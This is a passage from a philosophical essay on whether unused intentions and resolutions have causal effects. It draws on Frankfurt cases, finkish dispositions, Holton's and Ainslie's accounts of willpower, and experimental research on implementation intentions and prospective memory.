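Stevens's opinion contains a second formula. If the driver gave up the car unharmed, prosecutors must prove that the defendant would at least have attempted to cause serious harm if that had been necessary to take the car. This formula concerns what the defendant would have done, whereas the statute concerns what he intended. The same evidence will usually support both claims, but one can be true without the other.

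### Where intention and counterfactual come apart

Suppose a robber has decided to shoot any driver who resists, but he is more timid than he realises and would have run away as soon as a driver shouted at him. He has the intention the statute mentions, but he would not have tried to harm anyone.

The same can happen with better intentions. Victor, a building inspector, sincerely intends to refuse any bribe. He has told his colleagues so, he won't let builders buy him lunch, and he has taken on a mortgage that he can just afford on his salary. In thirty years nobody offers him a bribe. But if a builder had offered him £20,000 in the month when he fell behind with the mortgage, he would have taken it.

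Victor could have intended to refuse even if he would have given in to the builder. An intention *normally* controls conduct when the time comes, and one failure under unusual pressure is compatible with that. If he would have accepted the first £50 that anyone offered, it would be plausible that he never really intended to refuse. But his intention also affected what he said to colleagues and where he ate lunch, as intentions often do. It would be odd to say these were not the effects of an intention just because he would have given in to an offer that was never made.

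In the opposite case, the counterfactual is true but there is no intention. Suppose a ferry passenger would panic in a fire and push past children to reach the lifeboats. She doesn't intend to do this, has never thought about it, and would be ashamed to learn it. Her tendency to panic is real, but it doesn't lead her to find out where the lifeboats are, as a plan to reach them first might.

What someone would have done may not be settled. Victor would have refused £500 from a stranger but taken £20,000 from a friend, so it is unclear what he would have done if someone had offered him a bribe, with the amount and the person left unspecified. Some philosophers accept conditional excluded middle, the principle that either "he would have taken it" or "he would not have taken it" must be true. Others think that neither has to be true, and that we can say only that he might have taken it. On the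 second view, Victor still had an intention, but there may be no fact about what he would have done that could be a cause.

Counterfactuals also depend on what we hold fixed. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, discusses two people on top of a building with no safety net below. One says that the other would die if she jumped. The other replies that she has no death wish, so if she jumped, there would be a net. Neither seems to have said anything false, because the first holds the lack of a net fixed and the second holds her wish to live fixed. Now suppose that gangs in Ada's town approach only shopkeepers who look likely to pay. Someone could argue, as the second speaker does, that if a man had demanded money from Ada, she would have had to be a more timid woman, and so would have paid. On what Gallow calls the causal reading, we hold fixed whatever the demand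 would not have influenced, which includes the resolution she already had when the man came in.

Determinism complicates this. If the laws of nature are deterministic, nothing could have gone differently today unless the universe had begun differently or something had broken a law. Gallow's puzzle is that both seem false when we ask what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. David Lewis accepted that a law would have been broken, while Cian Dorr accepts that the universe would have begun differently. Gallow rejects a principle of logic that forces us to pick one of these, so he can say that neither the laws nor the beginning would have been different. The puzzle also arises when we ask what Ada would have done if a man had demanded money from her, since none did. If we had to imagine a different history all the way back, we would need an argument to show that she would still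 have had her resolution.

### Do dispositions do any work?

We could still wonder whether the fact that Ada would have called was itself a cause of something. The nearest well-studied question is whether dispositions are causes. In "Three Theses about Dispositions" (1982), Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson argue that they are not:

1. Every disposition has a causal basis. In a fragile glass, this is some feature of its molecular bonding that, together with a knock, causes it to break.
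2. The disposition is distinct from its basis, because things with different molecular structures can all be fragile.
3. The basis is all that we need from the glass to explain causally why it broke when something knocked it.
4. So there is nothing left for the fragility to do.

The argument closely resembles Kim's exclusion argument and can be answered in a similar way. David Armstrong held that a disposition is its basis, in which case the two don't compete as causes. On his view, the fragility of a glass and the fragility of a teacup would be different structures. Other philosophers reject the first premise because an electron's charge may be a disposition with no further basis. That may be right about electrons, but Ada's readiness to call surely had a basis in her brain.

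Jackson and Philip Pettit later suggested how a property can help to explain an effect without producing it. Suppose a sealed flask cracks because the water in it is boiling. A particular molecule started the crack by striking the glass hard enough, but the temperature of the water made it almost certain that some molecule would. Jackson and Pettit compare the temperature to a computer program, which ensures a result that the circuits produce. A "program explanation", as they call it, tells us something that an account of the particular molecule doesn't, namely that the flask would have cracked even if that molecule had missed. In the same way, fragility "programs for" breaking, since a fragile glass must have some structure or other that will make it break.

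Jennifer McKitrick defends a stronger view in "Are Dispositions Causally Relevant?" (2005). She argues that the answer depends on what causal relevance is, and that the most plausible accounts of it count dispositions as relevant. The glass's fragility is also relevant by the intervention test, because the knock would not have broken the glass if someone had toughened it beforehand.

But this debate concerns only the behaviour that a disposition would produce. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argue that fragility doesn't cause breaking, and their critics argue that it does. Ada never made her call, so the critics' view implies only that her readiness to call would have been a cause of it if she had. Even if the critics are wrong, her readiness might have had other effects, and an unused plan can matter only through those.

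Ned Block describes an effect of this kind in "Can the Mind Change the World?" (1990). He goes along with the myth that a bullfighter's red cape angers the bull because of its colour. The cape is also provocative, meaning that it has some property that angers bulls. The bull reacts to the red rather than to the provocativeness. But a society for the protection of animals might well be angry that the cape is provocative, since its members understand what the cape would do to a bull.

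Similarly, removal men wrap a glass in paper because they believe that it would break if they dropped it. So a disposition can apparently have effects without ever showing itself, by affecting what somebody believes. If someone had secretly swapped the glass for a toughened one with the same "fragile" label, the removal men would have wrapped it just as carefully, because they would have had the same belief. The fragility of the glass matters only if it affected that belief, for example because the manufacturer tested a few glasses before printing the labels.

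In Ada's case, the belief might be her own. She sets no cash aside for gangs because she expects to refuse them. If she were like Victor and would in fact have paid, she would still have set none aside.

### Interveners who never step in

The best-known story about an unused plan comes from a 1969 article by Harry Frankfurt. A man called Black wants Jones (not Klass's coffee-shop owner) to perform a certain action. Black would prefer to keep his involvement hidden, so he waits to see what Jones decides. If it becomes clear that Jones is going to decide against the action, Black will take steps to make him do it. But Jones decides on the action for his own reasons and performs it, and Black does nothing.

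Frankfurt's conclusion was that Jones is responsible for what he did, although he could not have done otherwise. Black's presence made the action unavoidable but played no part in bringing it about. We can check the second claim with the intervention test. Let *J* be 1 if Jones decides on the action by himself, let *B* be 1 if Black has his plan, and let *A* be 1 if Jones performs the action. Then *A* is 1 if at least one of *J* and *B* is 1:

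*A* = max(*J*, *B*)

In the story both are 1. Without Black's plan, *A* would still have been 1, because Jones had decided for himself. If the plan is absent, changing Jones's decision changes *A*. So Jones's decision caused the action and Black's plan did not.

Black's plan did make the action more secure, since a last-minute doubt could otherwise have stopped Jones. Hospitals buy backup generators for the same kind of security. But this security consists in what would have happened in other circumstances. It is not a further event in Jones's life, and if neither he nor anyone else knows about Black, it need not affect what they do.

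The plan does make a difference to Black, who has spent the afternoon watching Jones and might otherwise have gone to the cinema. Black also needs information about Jones. Critics of Frankfurt ask how Black could know in time what Jones was going to decide, and defenders usually give Jones some telltale sign, such as a blush. Being ready to intervene therefore involves actual processes that run from Jones to Black, even if none runs from Black to Jones. There would have been one from Black to Jones if Jones had noticed someone staring at him and felt uneasy.

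The second gunman, who stands ready to shoot if the first doesn't, is in the same position as Black. If he had stayed at home, the first gunman would still have killed the victim, so his readiness was not a cause of this death. Such readiness can cause deaths, though, as it would have done if the first gunman's weapon had jammed. It may also have had another effect that day. The first gunman may have been calmer, and so aimed better, because he knew someone was backing him up. If so, the second gunman's unused plan was among the causes of the death after all.

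Prevention can have back-ups too. Suppose that a regular police patrol would have kept every gang out of Ada's street whatever she had resolved. Then her resolution made no difference to whether anyone made demands of her, even if, without the patrol, a gang would have found out about it and stayed away. To show that her resolution kept her safe, one would have to rule out such a back-up.

### Dispositions that vanish when tested

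C. B. Martin drew attention to dispositions that philosophers call finkish, which come or go in the very circumstances that would reveal them. He imagined a device, the "electro-fink", connected to a dead wire. If a conductor touches the wire, the device instantly makes the wire live. Current would therefore flow if a conductor touched the wire, even though the wire is dead until then. The device can also work in reverse, making a live wire go dead when a conductor touches it.

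In an example from Lewis, a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass resolves that if anyone ever strikes it, he will cast a spell that instantly makes it no longer fragile. Nobody strikes it, so it remains an ordinary fragile glass, but it would not have broken if someone had struck it. The sorcerer's resolution is a plan he never carries out, yet it changes what would have happened to the glass without changing the glass itself.

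Lewis concluded that "it would break if struck" is too simple a definition of fragility. He proposed, roughly, that a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property that meets a condition: if the glass were struck and kept the property for long enough, the blow and the property would together cause it to break. The glass in the story fits this definition, because the spell works by taking the property away.

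A resolution may also be finkish. Suppose the sight of money on the table would have dissolved Victor's intention to refuse it before he reached for the notes. He may still have been disposed to refuse in Lewis's sense, since he would have refused if his intention had lasted another minute. Or perhaps he would have kept the intention, but something else would have overpowered it. Philosophers call this masking, and another example is packing that keeps a fragile glass from breaking when it falls. In both cases it is false that Victor would have refused, but his intention could still have kept him from accepting builders' lunches for thirty years.

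An official who resembled the dead wire would be the reverse of Victor. She has no view about bribes and lets builders buy her lunch every week, but the first envelope of cash would disgust her so much that she would immediately resolve to refuse it. It is true throughout her career that she would refuse a bribe. But she has no intention about bribes until an envelope arrives, so no such intention affects where she eats before then.

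### Changing what she would have done

Some philosophers, including D. H. Mellor, hold that causes are facts, so we can't rule out the fact that Ada would have called as a cause just because it is a fact. By the intervention test, it is a cause only if changing it alone would have changed something else. It is hard to say how anyone could change that fact alone.

Let *D* be 1 if a man demands money and 0 if nobody does. Let *S* be Ada's state of mind, including her resolution and her temper, and let *E* be her surroundings, including the telephone line. Whether she calls depends on all of these:

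*C* = *f*(*D*, *S*, *E*)

She made no call, which is the value *f*(0, *S*, *E*). If a man had come, she would have called, which is the value *f*(1, *S*, *E*). This second value is not a separate item in the shop, so one can change it only by changing her state of mind, her surroundings, or the function *f* itself.

It matters a great deal which of these one changes. Suppose that Ada's resolution leads her to prepare for a demand, for example by keeping the police station's number by the till, and that the telephone is her only way of reaching the police. Someone could make any of three changes overnight without her noticing.

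| Change | Would she have called? | Does she go on preparing? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Someone cuts the telephone line | No | Yes |
| A fierce temper replaces her resolution | Yes | No |
| Her resolution disappears and nothing replaces it | No | No |

Cutting the line comes closest to changing only whether Ada would have called, because it leaves her mind as it was. Her preparations continue as long as nobody picks up the telephone. If a temper replaces her resolution, she would still have called, but a temper would not lead her to keep telephone numbers by the till. In every row, she prepares exactly when she has the resolution. Her preparations coincide with the fact that she would have called only when the resolution accounts for both.

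The total on a bill makes a difference, although nobody can change it without changing some of the prices, because a card machine responds to a lower total in the same way whichever prices come down. The fact that Ada would have called is more like total cholesterol in an example from Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines. Total cholesterol is the sum of several kinds, and they suppose that one kind promotes heart disease while another protects against it. Lowering a patient's total cholesterol could therefore help or harm her heart, depending on which kind the treatment lowers. Similarly, there is no single answer to what would have happened to Ada's preparations if she had been someone who would not have called.

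Gallow's view of counterfactuals suggests why this is so. He thinks a causal counterfactual presupposes a system of causal influence, so we need to know what affects what before we can tell whether the counterfactual is true. On this view, "She would have called" describes how Ada's resolution, her temper and the telephone line would have worked together if a man had come in. While nobody came, each could still have effects of its own. The resolution could lead Ada to keep a number by the till, and the line could carry orders to her suppliers.

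## How a resolution holds against a later preference

Whether Ada would have called the police depends partly on whether she would have kept her resolution when the demand came. With a large man leaning on the counter, she might have preferred to pay, and might even have come to think it sensible. People make resolutions because they expect their preferences and judgments to shift like this. But it is not obvious how a decision made years earlier could lead someone to act against what she now wants and thinks best.

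### What an intention does in the meantime

Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, quotes a case from Bratman. Ann likes good beer with dinner and a good book afterwards, but she can't concentrate on the book after more than one beer. Before dinner, she prefers one beer and the book to several beers and no book. But every evening, after the first beer, she briefly prefers to have a second.

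Suppose Ann decides at lunchtime to read tonight. On Bratman's account, her intention affects the rest of her day in three ways. It requires her to plan the means, such as getting the book from the library before closing time. It rules out incompatible options, so if a friend suggests a film at eight, she doesn't need to weigh the film against the book. It also resists reconsideration, so she doesn't keep asking herself whether reading is still the best plan.

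A mere desire to read would not do this. Ann could want both to read and to see the film, but it would be irrational to intend both while knowing that she can't do both. The resistance to reconsideration supports the other two effects, because there would be little point in fetching the book if she were going to decide from scratch at eight. The usual justification for this resistance, given in Sun's *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, is that people often lack the time, information or clarity of mind to deliberate well on the spot.

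Plans with back-ups complicate the demand for consistency. The philosopher Richard Holton imagines a man who plans to shift a fallen tree with a crowbar. If that fails, he will try a chainsaw, then his car, and finally pay a removal service. Holton thinks the man only partially intends each of these. Ginet, in a review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, replies that the man fully intends them all, but that each after the first is conditional on the earlier ones failing. If the crowbar works, the man doesn't need the back-ups, but they never conflicted with his using it.

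### When temptation changes the judgement

Philosophers have traditionally equated weakness of will with akrasia, which means acting against one's own judgement of what is best. Holton (2003), in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, argues instead that being weak-willed means being too ready to abandon one's resolutions. He describes a man who is convinced he should give up meat but keeps eating it. The man is akratic whether or not he has resolved to stop. We would call him weak-willed if he has vowed many times to stop and gives in whenever he sees a steak, but probably not if he cheerfully admits that he is inconsistent and has never intended to stop.

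People can also be weak-willed without being akratic, because temptation often changes what they think best. Holton calls this judgement shift. After her first beer, Ann may think that a second is just what the evening needs and that the book can wait. If she orders one, she acts on her judgement, but she still abandons a resolution because of the desire it was meant to defeat. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, reports one of Holton's explanations for the shift. People foresee that they will give in, and they find it uncomfortable to expect to do something they disapprove of, so they stop disapproving.

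If Ann's judgement and her strongest desire both favour the beer, neither can explain why she refuses it. Holton argues that people have a separate capacity, will-power, which can keep a resolution in place against a strong desire. He rejects the view that a resolution is simply another force, which wins whenever it is stronger than the desire, because sticking to a resolution usually takes effort and letting the stronger force win would take none. Cohen and Handfield (2010), in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, also treat resolve as a distinct capacity and use it to explain weak-willed behaviour that isn't akratic.

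### Refusing to reconsider

On Holton's account, will-power works mainly by preventing reconsideration. Fully reconsidering a resolution means suspending it while thinking it over, and with a beer in front of her Ann is unlikely to reinstate it. But she can remind herself of her resolution, and even of her reasons for it, without suspending it. She doesn't have to keep beer out of her thoughts, which would probably be impossible. Holton points out that someone asked not to think of the number two will think of it at once, but almost anyone can comply with a request not to do a long multiplication, because multiplying takes several steps. He suggests that revising a resolution also takes several steps.

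His 2009 book makes this part of the definition of a resolution, which becomes a pair of intentions. Ann intends to stop at one beer and also intends not to let temptation deflect her from that intention.

Some of Holton's evidence comes from Walter Mischel's experiments with children, who could ring a bell to get one cookie at once or get two by waiting for an adult to come. Children who could see either reward were far worse at waiting than those who could see neither. The successful ones sang, covered their eyes or quietly repeated that they were waiting for two cookies, and one took a nap. These results fit the idea that looking at a reward prompts reconsideration. However, they may only show that distraction works, and Holton accepts that a child who no longer has to make an effort is not using will-power.

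To show that will-power is a separate capacity, Holton cites experiments in which resisting one temptation seemed to make people give up sooner on a later task. In one, people who had made themselves eat radishes instead of chocolates spent less time on difficult puzzles. Later attempts to repeat such experiments, with corrections for bias, found a small effect or none, so the experiments now give little support to his comparison of will-power to a muscle that tires. He also acknowledges that they would not show that will-power works by blocking reconsideration.

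Liberman objects that the second intention in Holton's pair, the intention not to reconsider the first, is just as vulnerable to temptation. Suppose the beer gives Ann an apparent reason to drink it. She then has an apparent reason to intend to drink it, and so to reconsider her intention to stop at one. But she can't rationally reconsider that intention while still intending not to reconsider it. So she has an equally strong apparent reason to reconsider the second intention. Liberman proposes replacing it with a desire not to reconsider, backed by Ann's wish to be someone who carries out her plans. Bruxvoort replies that temptation can overwhelm this desire as well, and thinks the most rational solution is to develop a character that isn't tempted.

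Liberman's argument shows that Ann would probably give up her resolution if she reconsidered it, but not that she has to reconsider it. Holton says that refusing to reconsider must come from unreflective habits, because anyone who is deciding whether to reconsider has already begun to do so. This is a good reply, but it makes the second intention less important. If habit keeps Ann from reconsidering, that intention may do little more than mark this resolution as one that the habit should protect.

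### Can deciding create a reason?

Sun starts instead with a gambler described by Jean-Paul Sartre. Afraid of ruin and of disappointing his family, he resolves to stop gambling, but at the table the next day his resolution seems to have no hold on him. He decides that he ought to play, and sits down. Bratman could say that people who keep their resolutions do better in the long run. Sun replies that the gambler could lapse once without losing those benefits, so they don't explain why it is irrational for him to play now.

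Sun answers that his resolution gave him an additional reason not to play. In one of her examples, a friend who has got up at six to do yoga explains that she told herself the night before that she would. Sun finds this explanation reasonable, even if the friend is too tired to appreciate her original reasons. Sun compares resolving to promising. Promising to meet someone at the airport lets them expect you and plan around that. Similarly, if Ann resolves to read tonight, she can plan tomorrow on the assumption that she will have finished the book.

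The standard difficulty is the bootstrapping objection. Suppose you have no reason for or against doing something, and you happen to decide to do it. If deciding gives you a reason, the balance of reasons now favours doing it, so you ought to do it. John Broome finds this implausible, asking "How could you create a reason for yourself out of nothing?" It would be worse still if people could make foolish or cruel actions reasonable by resolving to do them.

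Sun replies that promises create reasons too, and nobody objects that this is bootstrapping. If circumstances change enough, a promise lapses, and so does a resolution. Philosophers disagree about whether a promise to do something immoral creates any reason to do it, and she thinks either view would work for resolutions. Sun accepts that someone who resolves to watch television when she knows she should be working gains a reason to watch, but says it is too weak to make watching rational, because only resolutions that express where a person really stands create strong reasons.

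This handles the foolish cases better than it handles Broome's, because even a very weak reason is decisive when there are no others on either side. Another weakness of the comparison with promises is that the person who receives a promise can release the one who made it. If Ann has made herself a promise, she can presumably release herself as soon as she wants a second beer. Liberman notes that some philosophers doubt for this reason that promises to oneself are binding.

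Another option is to say that rationality requires only coherence, so Ann must either take the means to her end or give up the end. This involves no bootstrapping, because she can satisfy the requirement by giving up her resolution. But it doesn't explain why the gambler shouldn't give up his resolution.

Holton's solution is to separate reconsidering a resolution from revising it. He imagines a young smoker who has good reason to quit soon, but no particular reason to quit today rather than next week. If she has resolved to quit today, it seems reasonable for her to refuse this morning's cigarette. If she has resolved to quit next week, refusing it seems pointless. So the resolution itself appears to make refusing reasonable. Holton says that it gives her a reason not to reopen the question when the desire for a cigarette prompts her to. If she does reopen it, the resolution is only one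 consideration among many and may not decide the matter. Holton therefore doesn't have to say that she can make refusing the better choice just by deciding to refuse. But his view implies that a reasonable person may keep a resolution that she would reasonably drop if she thought about it, and Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle tests whether that is acceptable.

Whether Ann has a reason is also a separate question from what makes her refuse the beer. On Sun's view, Sartre's gambler has the reason and plays anyway. For the reason to explain Ann's refusal, she must remember her resolution and treat it as counting against the beer. She could do that even if Sun were wrong. The friend who does yoga would still get up if her resolution gave her no reason, as long as she thought it did.

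### Today's choice as a precedent

According to the psychiatrist George Ainslie, a person can resist temptation because of what she expects of herself. Ainslie, in *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, says that this process requires no separately motivated faculty of will. It depends instead on how people value future rewards. If *A* is the value of a reward when it arrives, *D* is the delay in days and *k* measures impatience, then on a hyperbolic formula its value now is

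*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

Suppose that Marta has a *k* of 1 per day, and that her favourite series is on tonight, in five days and in ten days. Staying up to watch an episode is worth 55 to her at the time. Going to bed instead is worth 100 the next day, when she is rested. Tonight, watching is worth 55 and going to bed is worth 100/2 = 50, so she watches. But for the episode in five days, the values are now 55/6, or about 9.2, and 100/7, or about 14.3. She therefore prefers to go to bed that night, but her preference will reverse about five hours before the episode.

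This reversal depends on the shape of the discount curve. If each day of delay halved the value of a reward, going to bed tonight would still be worth 50, but watching would be worth more even five days in advance, at about 1.7 against 1.6. Adding up more evenings would never change the result. Sun cites experiments by Ainslie and Nick Haslam suggesting that most people discount hyperbolically.

Now let Marta add up all three evenings, as they look to her tonight:

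| Plan | Tonight | Day 5 | Day 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch every time | 55.0 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 69.2 |
| Go to bed every time | 50.0 | 14.3 | 8.3 | 72.6 |
| Watch tonight, then go to bed | 55.0 | 14.3 | 8.3 | 77.6 |

Going to bed every time is better than watching every time, but watching tonight and reforming next week is better than both, so adding up the evenings isn't enough. Marta also has to think that if she gave in now, she would give in every time, and that if she held out, she would keep holding out. She then has only the first two plans to choose between, and she goes to bed. If we removed this thought and left her rewards and impatience unchanged, she would watch. By the intervention test, the thought is therefore a cause of her going to bed tonight, even though the run of three late nights she wants to avoid never happens.

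Going to bed tonight is worth 5 less to her than watching, and going to bed on both later evenings instead of watching is worth about 8.5 to her now. So she will hold out, even without being certain, if she thinks that this makes her at least 59 percentage points more likely to hold out on each later evening. But if she were sure of what she would do on those evenings whatever she did tonight, she would lose nothing by watching tonight, even if she was sure that she would go to bed on both of them.

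### Does the thought have to be true?

Marta's belief affects her tonight whether or not it is true. It is in fact false, though it gives her two good nights' sleep. On day 5, she still believes that her choice will settle the remaining evenings, so going to bed narrowly beats watching, by a total of 64.3 to 64.2. On day 10 there are no more episodes to consider, so she compares 55 for watching with 50 for going to bed, and watches.

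She would have done worse if she had thought it through. Had she realised that she would watch on day 10 whatever she did earlier, she would have had no later restraint to protect by resisting on day 5, and therefore none to protect tonight. Ainslie's mechanism better suits temptations such as smoking, which usually have no known last occasion.

The belief that giving in once would mean giving in every time can make itself true. Suppose a smoker believes that one cigarette would mean smoking for good. If she has one and concludes that she is a smoker again, she has nothing left to protect by refusing the next, so she smokes that too. If she had regarded the first as a slip, she might have refused the second. So whether one cigarette would lead to smoking for good may depend partly on whether she believes it would, and she won't find out if she never has one.

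The thought could also be true because her character determines all her choices, and today's choice only reveals that character. Giving in would then be a sign that she will smoke later, but not a cause of it. The thought might still stop her from smoking today. In Ada's case, a similar thought would probably have been true simply because the gangs wanted money every week, and a gang is likely to return to a shopkeeper who pays.

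Holton doubts that a reasonable smoker would hold either belief that Ainslie's mechanism requires: that if she resists one cigarette she will resist the rest, and that if she smokes one she will never quit. Resisting often gets harder over the first few weeks, and many people quit only after several attempts. He accepts that such beliefs can motivate someone to use her will-power, but denies that they can replace it. His objection has less force if the smoker only needs to think that today's choice affects her chance of quitting.

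If Marta learned that the series was ending tonight, she would have no reason left to go to bed on Ainslie's account, but on Holton's she might go anyway because she refused to reopen the question. Asking her to think about the benefits of sleep should help on Ainslie's account but is risky on Holton's, since she may start to reconsider. Holton cites research by Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller in which thinking about the benefits of holding out made people more likely to give in when the two rewards were of similar value. When the reward for holding out was much larger, thinking about the benefits seemed to strengthen their resolve. Both mechanisms may therefore exist.

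### Choosing in bundles

Self-prediction is hard to test because, as *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* points out, people's expectations and preferences affect each other. Experimenters have mostly tested parts of the process instead. In one experiment, people faced a weekly choice, for five weeks, between a smaller, sooner food reward and a larger, later one. They were more likely to prefer the larger reward in the first week if that choice also settled the other four.

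Experiments by Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello, and later by Andre Hofmeyr, Ainslie and two colleagues, also tested whether a suggestion would be enough. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a systematic review, describes their three conditions:

- In the free condition, participants made a series of separate choices, for example one every two weeks.
- In the suggested condition, they faced the same choices, but the experimenters told them at the start that people's first choice usually predicts their later ones. They remained free to choose differently each time.
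- In the forced condition, the first choice settled the whole series.

In both studies, participants discounted delayed rewards most in the free condition, less in the suggested condition and least in the forced condition. Hofmeyr and his colleagues found the effect of the suggestion in cigarette smokers. Of the four bundling experiments in the review, three found that bundling reduced discounting and one did not.

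The forced condition supports the arithmetic in Marta's table, but it doesn't show that her thought is needed, because the experimenters had already ruled out giving in once and reforming later. Forced bundling also makes animals more patient, though they presumably don't reason about precedents. The suggested condition is better evidence for Ainslie's mechanism, since the experimenters changed only what they told participants about their future choices. But some participants may have taken the remark as a hint to choose carefully. The rewards were also small, the series was short, and the effects were not dramatic.

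Thinking about future choices can also have the opposite effect. Some psychologists have found that people are more likely to take a tempting option when they see it as the first of several similar choices, apparently because they expect to choose better next time. This is the third plan in Marta's table. Reminding her of the later episodes could lead her to stay up tonight, unless she also believes that tonight's choice affects what she will do then.

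## What experiments on people show

People who intend to exercise do exercise more often than people who don't. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, combined 92 studies and found a correlation of 0.41 between intention and exercise. But good health and free time could lead someone both to intend to exercise and to exercise, even if the intention contributed nothing. To find out whether intentions make a difference, an experimenter has to change people's intentions and see whether their behaviour changes too.

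### Changing what people intend

Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people either to a treatment that strengthened an intention or to a control group, and later compared what the two groups did. Because assignment was random, the groups should have been about equal in health and free time.

Webb and Sheeran report the results as values of *d*, a standard measure of the size of an effect:

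*d* = (average of treated group − average of control group) / standard deviation

The treatments changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations on average and behaviour by 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75% of the control group on intention and about 64% on behaviour. So changing what people intend seems to change what they do, though behaviour changes less than intention.

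Part of the gap may come from how psychologists measure intentions. People typically rate how strongly they agree with a statement such as "I intend to exercise three times next week". Someone who moves from four to five on a seven-point scale counts as having a stronger intention, but she may still be undecided. If so, she doesn't yet have an intention in Bratman's sense, and it wouldn't be surprising if she didn't exercise.

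Other people form an intention and later change it. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, report that strong intentions are more stable than weak ones and predict behaviour better. Even a strong intention can fail because the person forgets it or finds the swimming pool closed. Some treated people would have exercised anyway, so a stronger intention could add little to what they did.

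There is also reason to think 0.36 is too high. The intervention test concerns what happens when we change the intention *alone*, but a leaflet about heart disease may both strengthen a reader's intention to exercise and tell her where the nearest pool is. If knowing where it is separately makes her more likely to go, part of the change in her behaviour is not an effect of her intention.

### If-then plans

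Experiments on "implementation intentions" come closer to changing one thing at a time. An implementation intention is a conditional intention that names a cue and a response, such as "If I have finished breakfast, then I'll ring the surgery". In a typical experiment, all the participants already have the same goal, such as seeing a doctor, and the experimenters ask only some of them to form an if-then plan. So the groups differ mainly in whether they have a conditional intention.

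According to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*, such a plan makes the cue easier to notice and links it to the response, so that the person can start without deliberating again. In Dretske's terms, forming the plan is a structuring cause, and the end of breakfast is the trigger.

The first large meta-analysis, *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006), found an average effect of 0.65 across 94 tests. Later estimates are lower. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) covered 642 tests and found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. According to The Behavioral Scientist, the overall average was 0.36 and the average for behaviour was 0.27.

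Even these figures may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that found an effect. One correction for this barely changed the overall average, but another reduced it to 0.15.

Sheeran and colleagues also found larger effects when people were highly motivated, when they rehearsed their plans, and when the plans had an if-then form. The last finding suggests that a plan's conditional structure matters, not just the time someone spends thinking about a goal.

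Rogers, Milkman and colleagues (2015) make the case for using planning prompts in public policy, since they are cheap and help people do what they already mean to do. Trials outside the laboratory have had very uneven results, however:

| Behaviour | With a planning prompt | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Attending cervical screening | 92% | 69% |
| Getting a flu vaccination | 37.3% | 33.1% |
| Voting in a primary election | 43.8% | 42.9% |
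| Gym visits in two weeks | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The screening study included only 114 women, most of whom were already keen to attend. The voting trial included 287,228 people, but the callers failed to reach many of the people they were meant to prompt. Among those they did reach, the estimated effect was 4.1 percentage points. It was 9.1 points in households with one eligible voter and not significant in larger ones, possibly because people who live together already discuss when they will vote. The comparison group received no call, so part of the effect may have come from the call rather than the plan.

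The gym trial randomised 877 members of a private gym. Half planned the days and times they would exercise over the next two weeks, while the others recorded when they had exercised over the previous two. The planners went to the gym no more often than the others. After adjusting for earlier attendance, the researchers could rule out an increase of more than about 2%.

Members who made plans were more than twice as likely to come on a day they had planned to come as on another day. They presumably planned visits for days when they were likely to go anyway, so the plans predicted the visits without increasing their number. If the researchers had looked only at the planners, they might have concluded that planning works very well. Planning could still have moved some visits from one day to another, which would not show in the totals.

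Most of the successful prompts concerned something people had to do once, in a short period, and might otherwise have forgotten. In the flu trial, the prompts worked at sites that offered vaccinations on a single day but not at sites that offered them on several days. Writing down a date and a time helped, but writing down only a date had no significant effect. *Do Planning Prompts Increase Gym Attendance?* (2019) also suggests that prompts may be more effective when people have few opportunities to act. Someone who misses the gym on Tuesday can go on Wednesday. Gym members also have routines, and those who planned their visits did so unrealistically, scheduling about seven each and making 2.3.

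These trials test whether adding a detailed plan to a goal changes what people do. They don't test the effect of intending to go to the gym, since members in both groups presumably intended to go. So the failure of planning to change gym attendance isn't evidence that intentions have no effect.

If-then plans can also affect behaviour in situations they were not meant for. In *More than planned*, Bieleke, Gollwitzer and Legrand found unfavourable effects in situations that differed from the planned one but called for the same response. A plan that connects a response to one cue may therefore make it harder to respond to another. This is a reason to look for a plan's effects when its condition doesn't hold.

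### A cue that never comes

The closest experimental counterpart to Ada's resolution comes from research on prospective memory, which is memory for things one means to do later. In the usual design, which Gilles Einstein and Mark McDaniel introduced, the experimenter gives participants an absorbing "ongoing task" and also asks them to do something else if a certain cue appears. The ongoing task is often lexical decision, in which participants decide as fast as they can whether each string of letters they see is a word.

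Smith (2003), in *The Cost of Remembering to Remember in Event-Based Prospective Memory*, compared people who only had to decide whether strings of letters were words with people who also had to remember to respond to certain target words. The second group took longer to classify the strings that weren't targets. Psychologists call this slowing, a fraction of a second per string, the "cost" of the intention.

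Smith's participants who slowed down more were also better at remembering to respond to the targets. She did not find this pattern when the additional task was to recognise words from earlier instead of carrying out an intention. This suggests that the slowing had something to do with being ready to act, and was not simply due to having more to remember.

However, Smith's participants sometimes saw a target, and responding to one may have kept them alert for the next. Testing an unused plan requires an experiment with no targets.

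*How important is importance for prospective memory?* describes an experiment in which Loft and colleagues asked participants to press a key if any of eight words appeared during a lexical decision task. Some participants never saw any of the eight words. The experimenters also varied how important they said the key-pressing task was. Participants made lexical decisions more slowly when the experimenters stressed its importance, even if they never saw any of the words.

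These participants formed a conditional intention whose condition was never met, and how seriously they took it affected how fast they worked. The effect came about within the participants themselves, through something like forethought. They never had the chance to carry out the plan, and nobody else detected it and treated them differently, as a gang might treat Ada.

Telling participants that the task was important gave them a reason to care about not missing a target, but no reason to think one more likely. This suggests that the slowing comes from intending to respond to a target and not merely from expecting one, though anyone might work more slowly if she thought something was about to appear. Expectation is probably still necessary for the effect, since someone certain that no target would come would have nothing to watch for.

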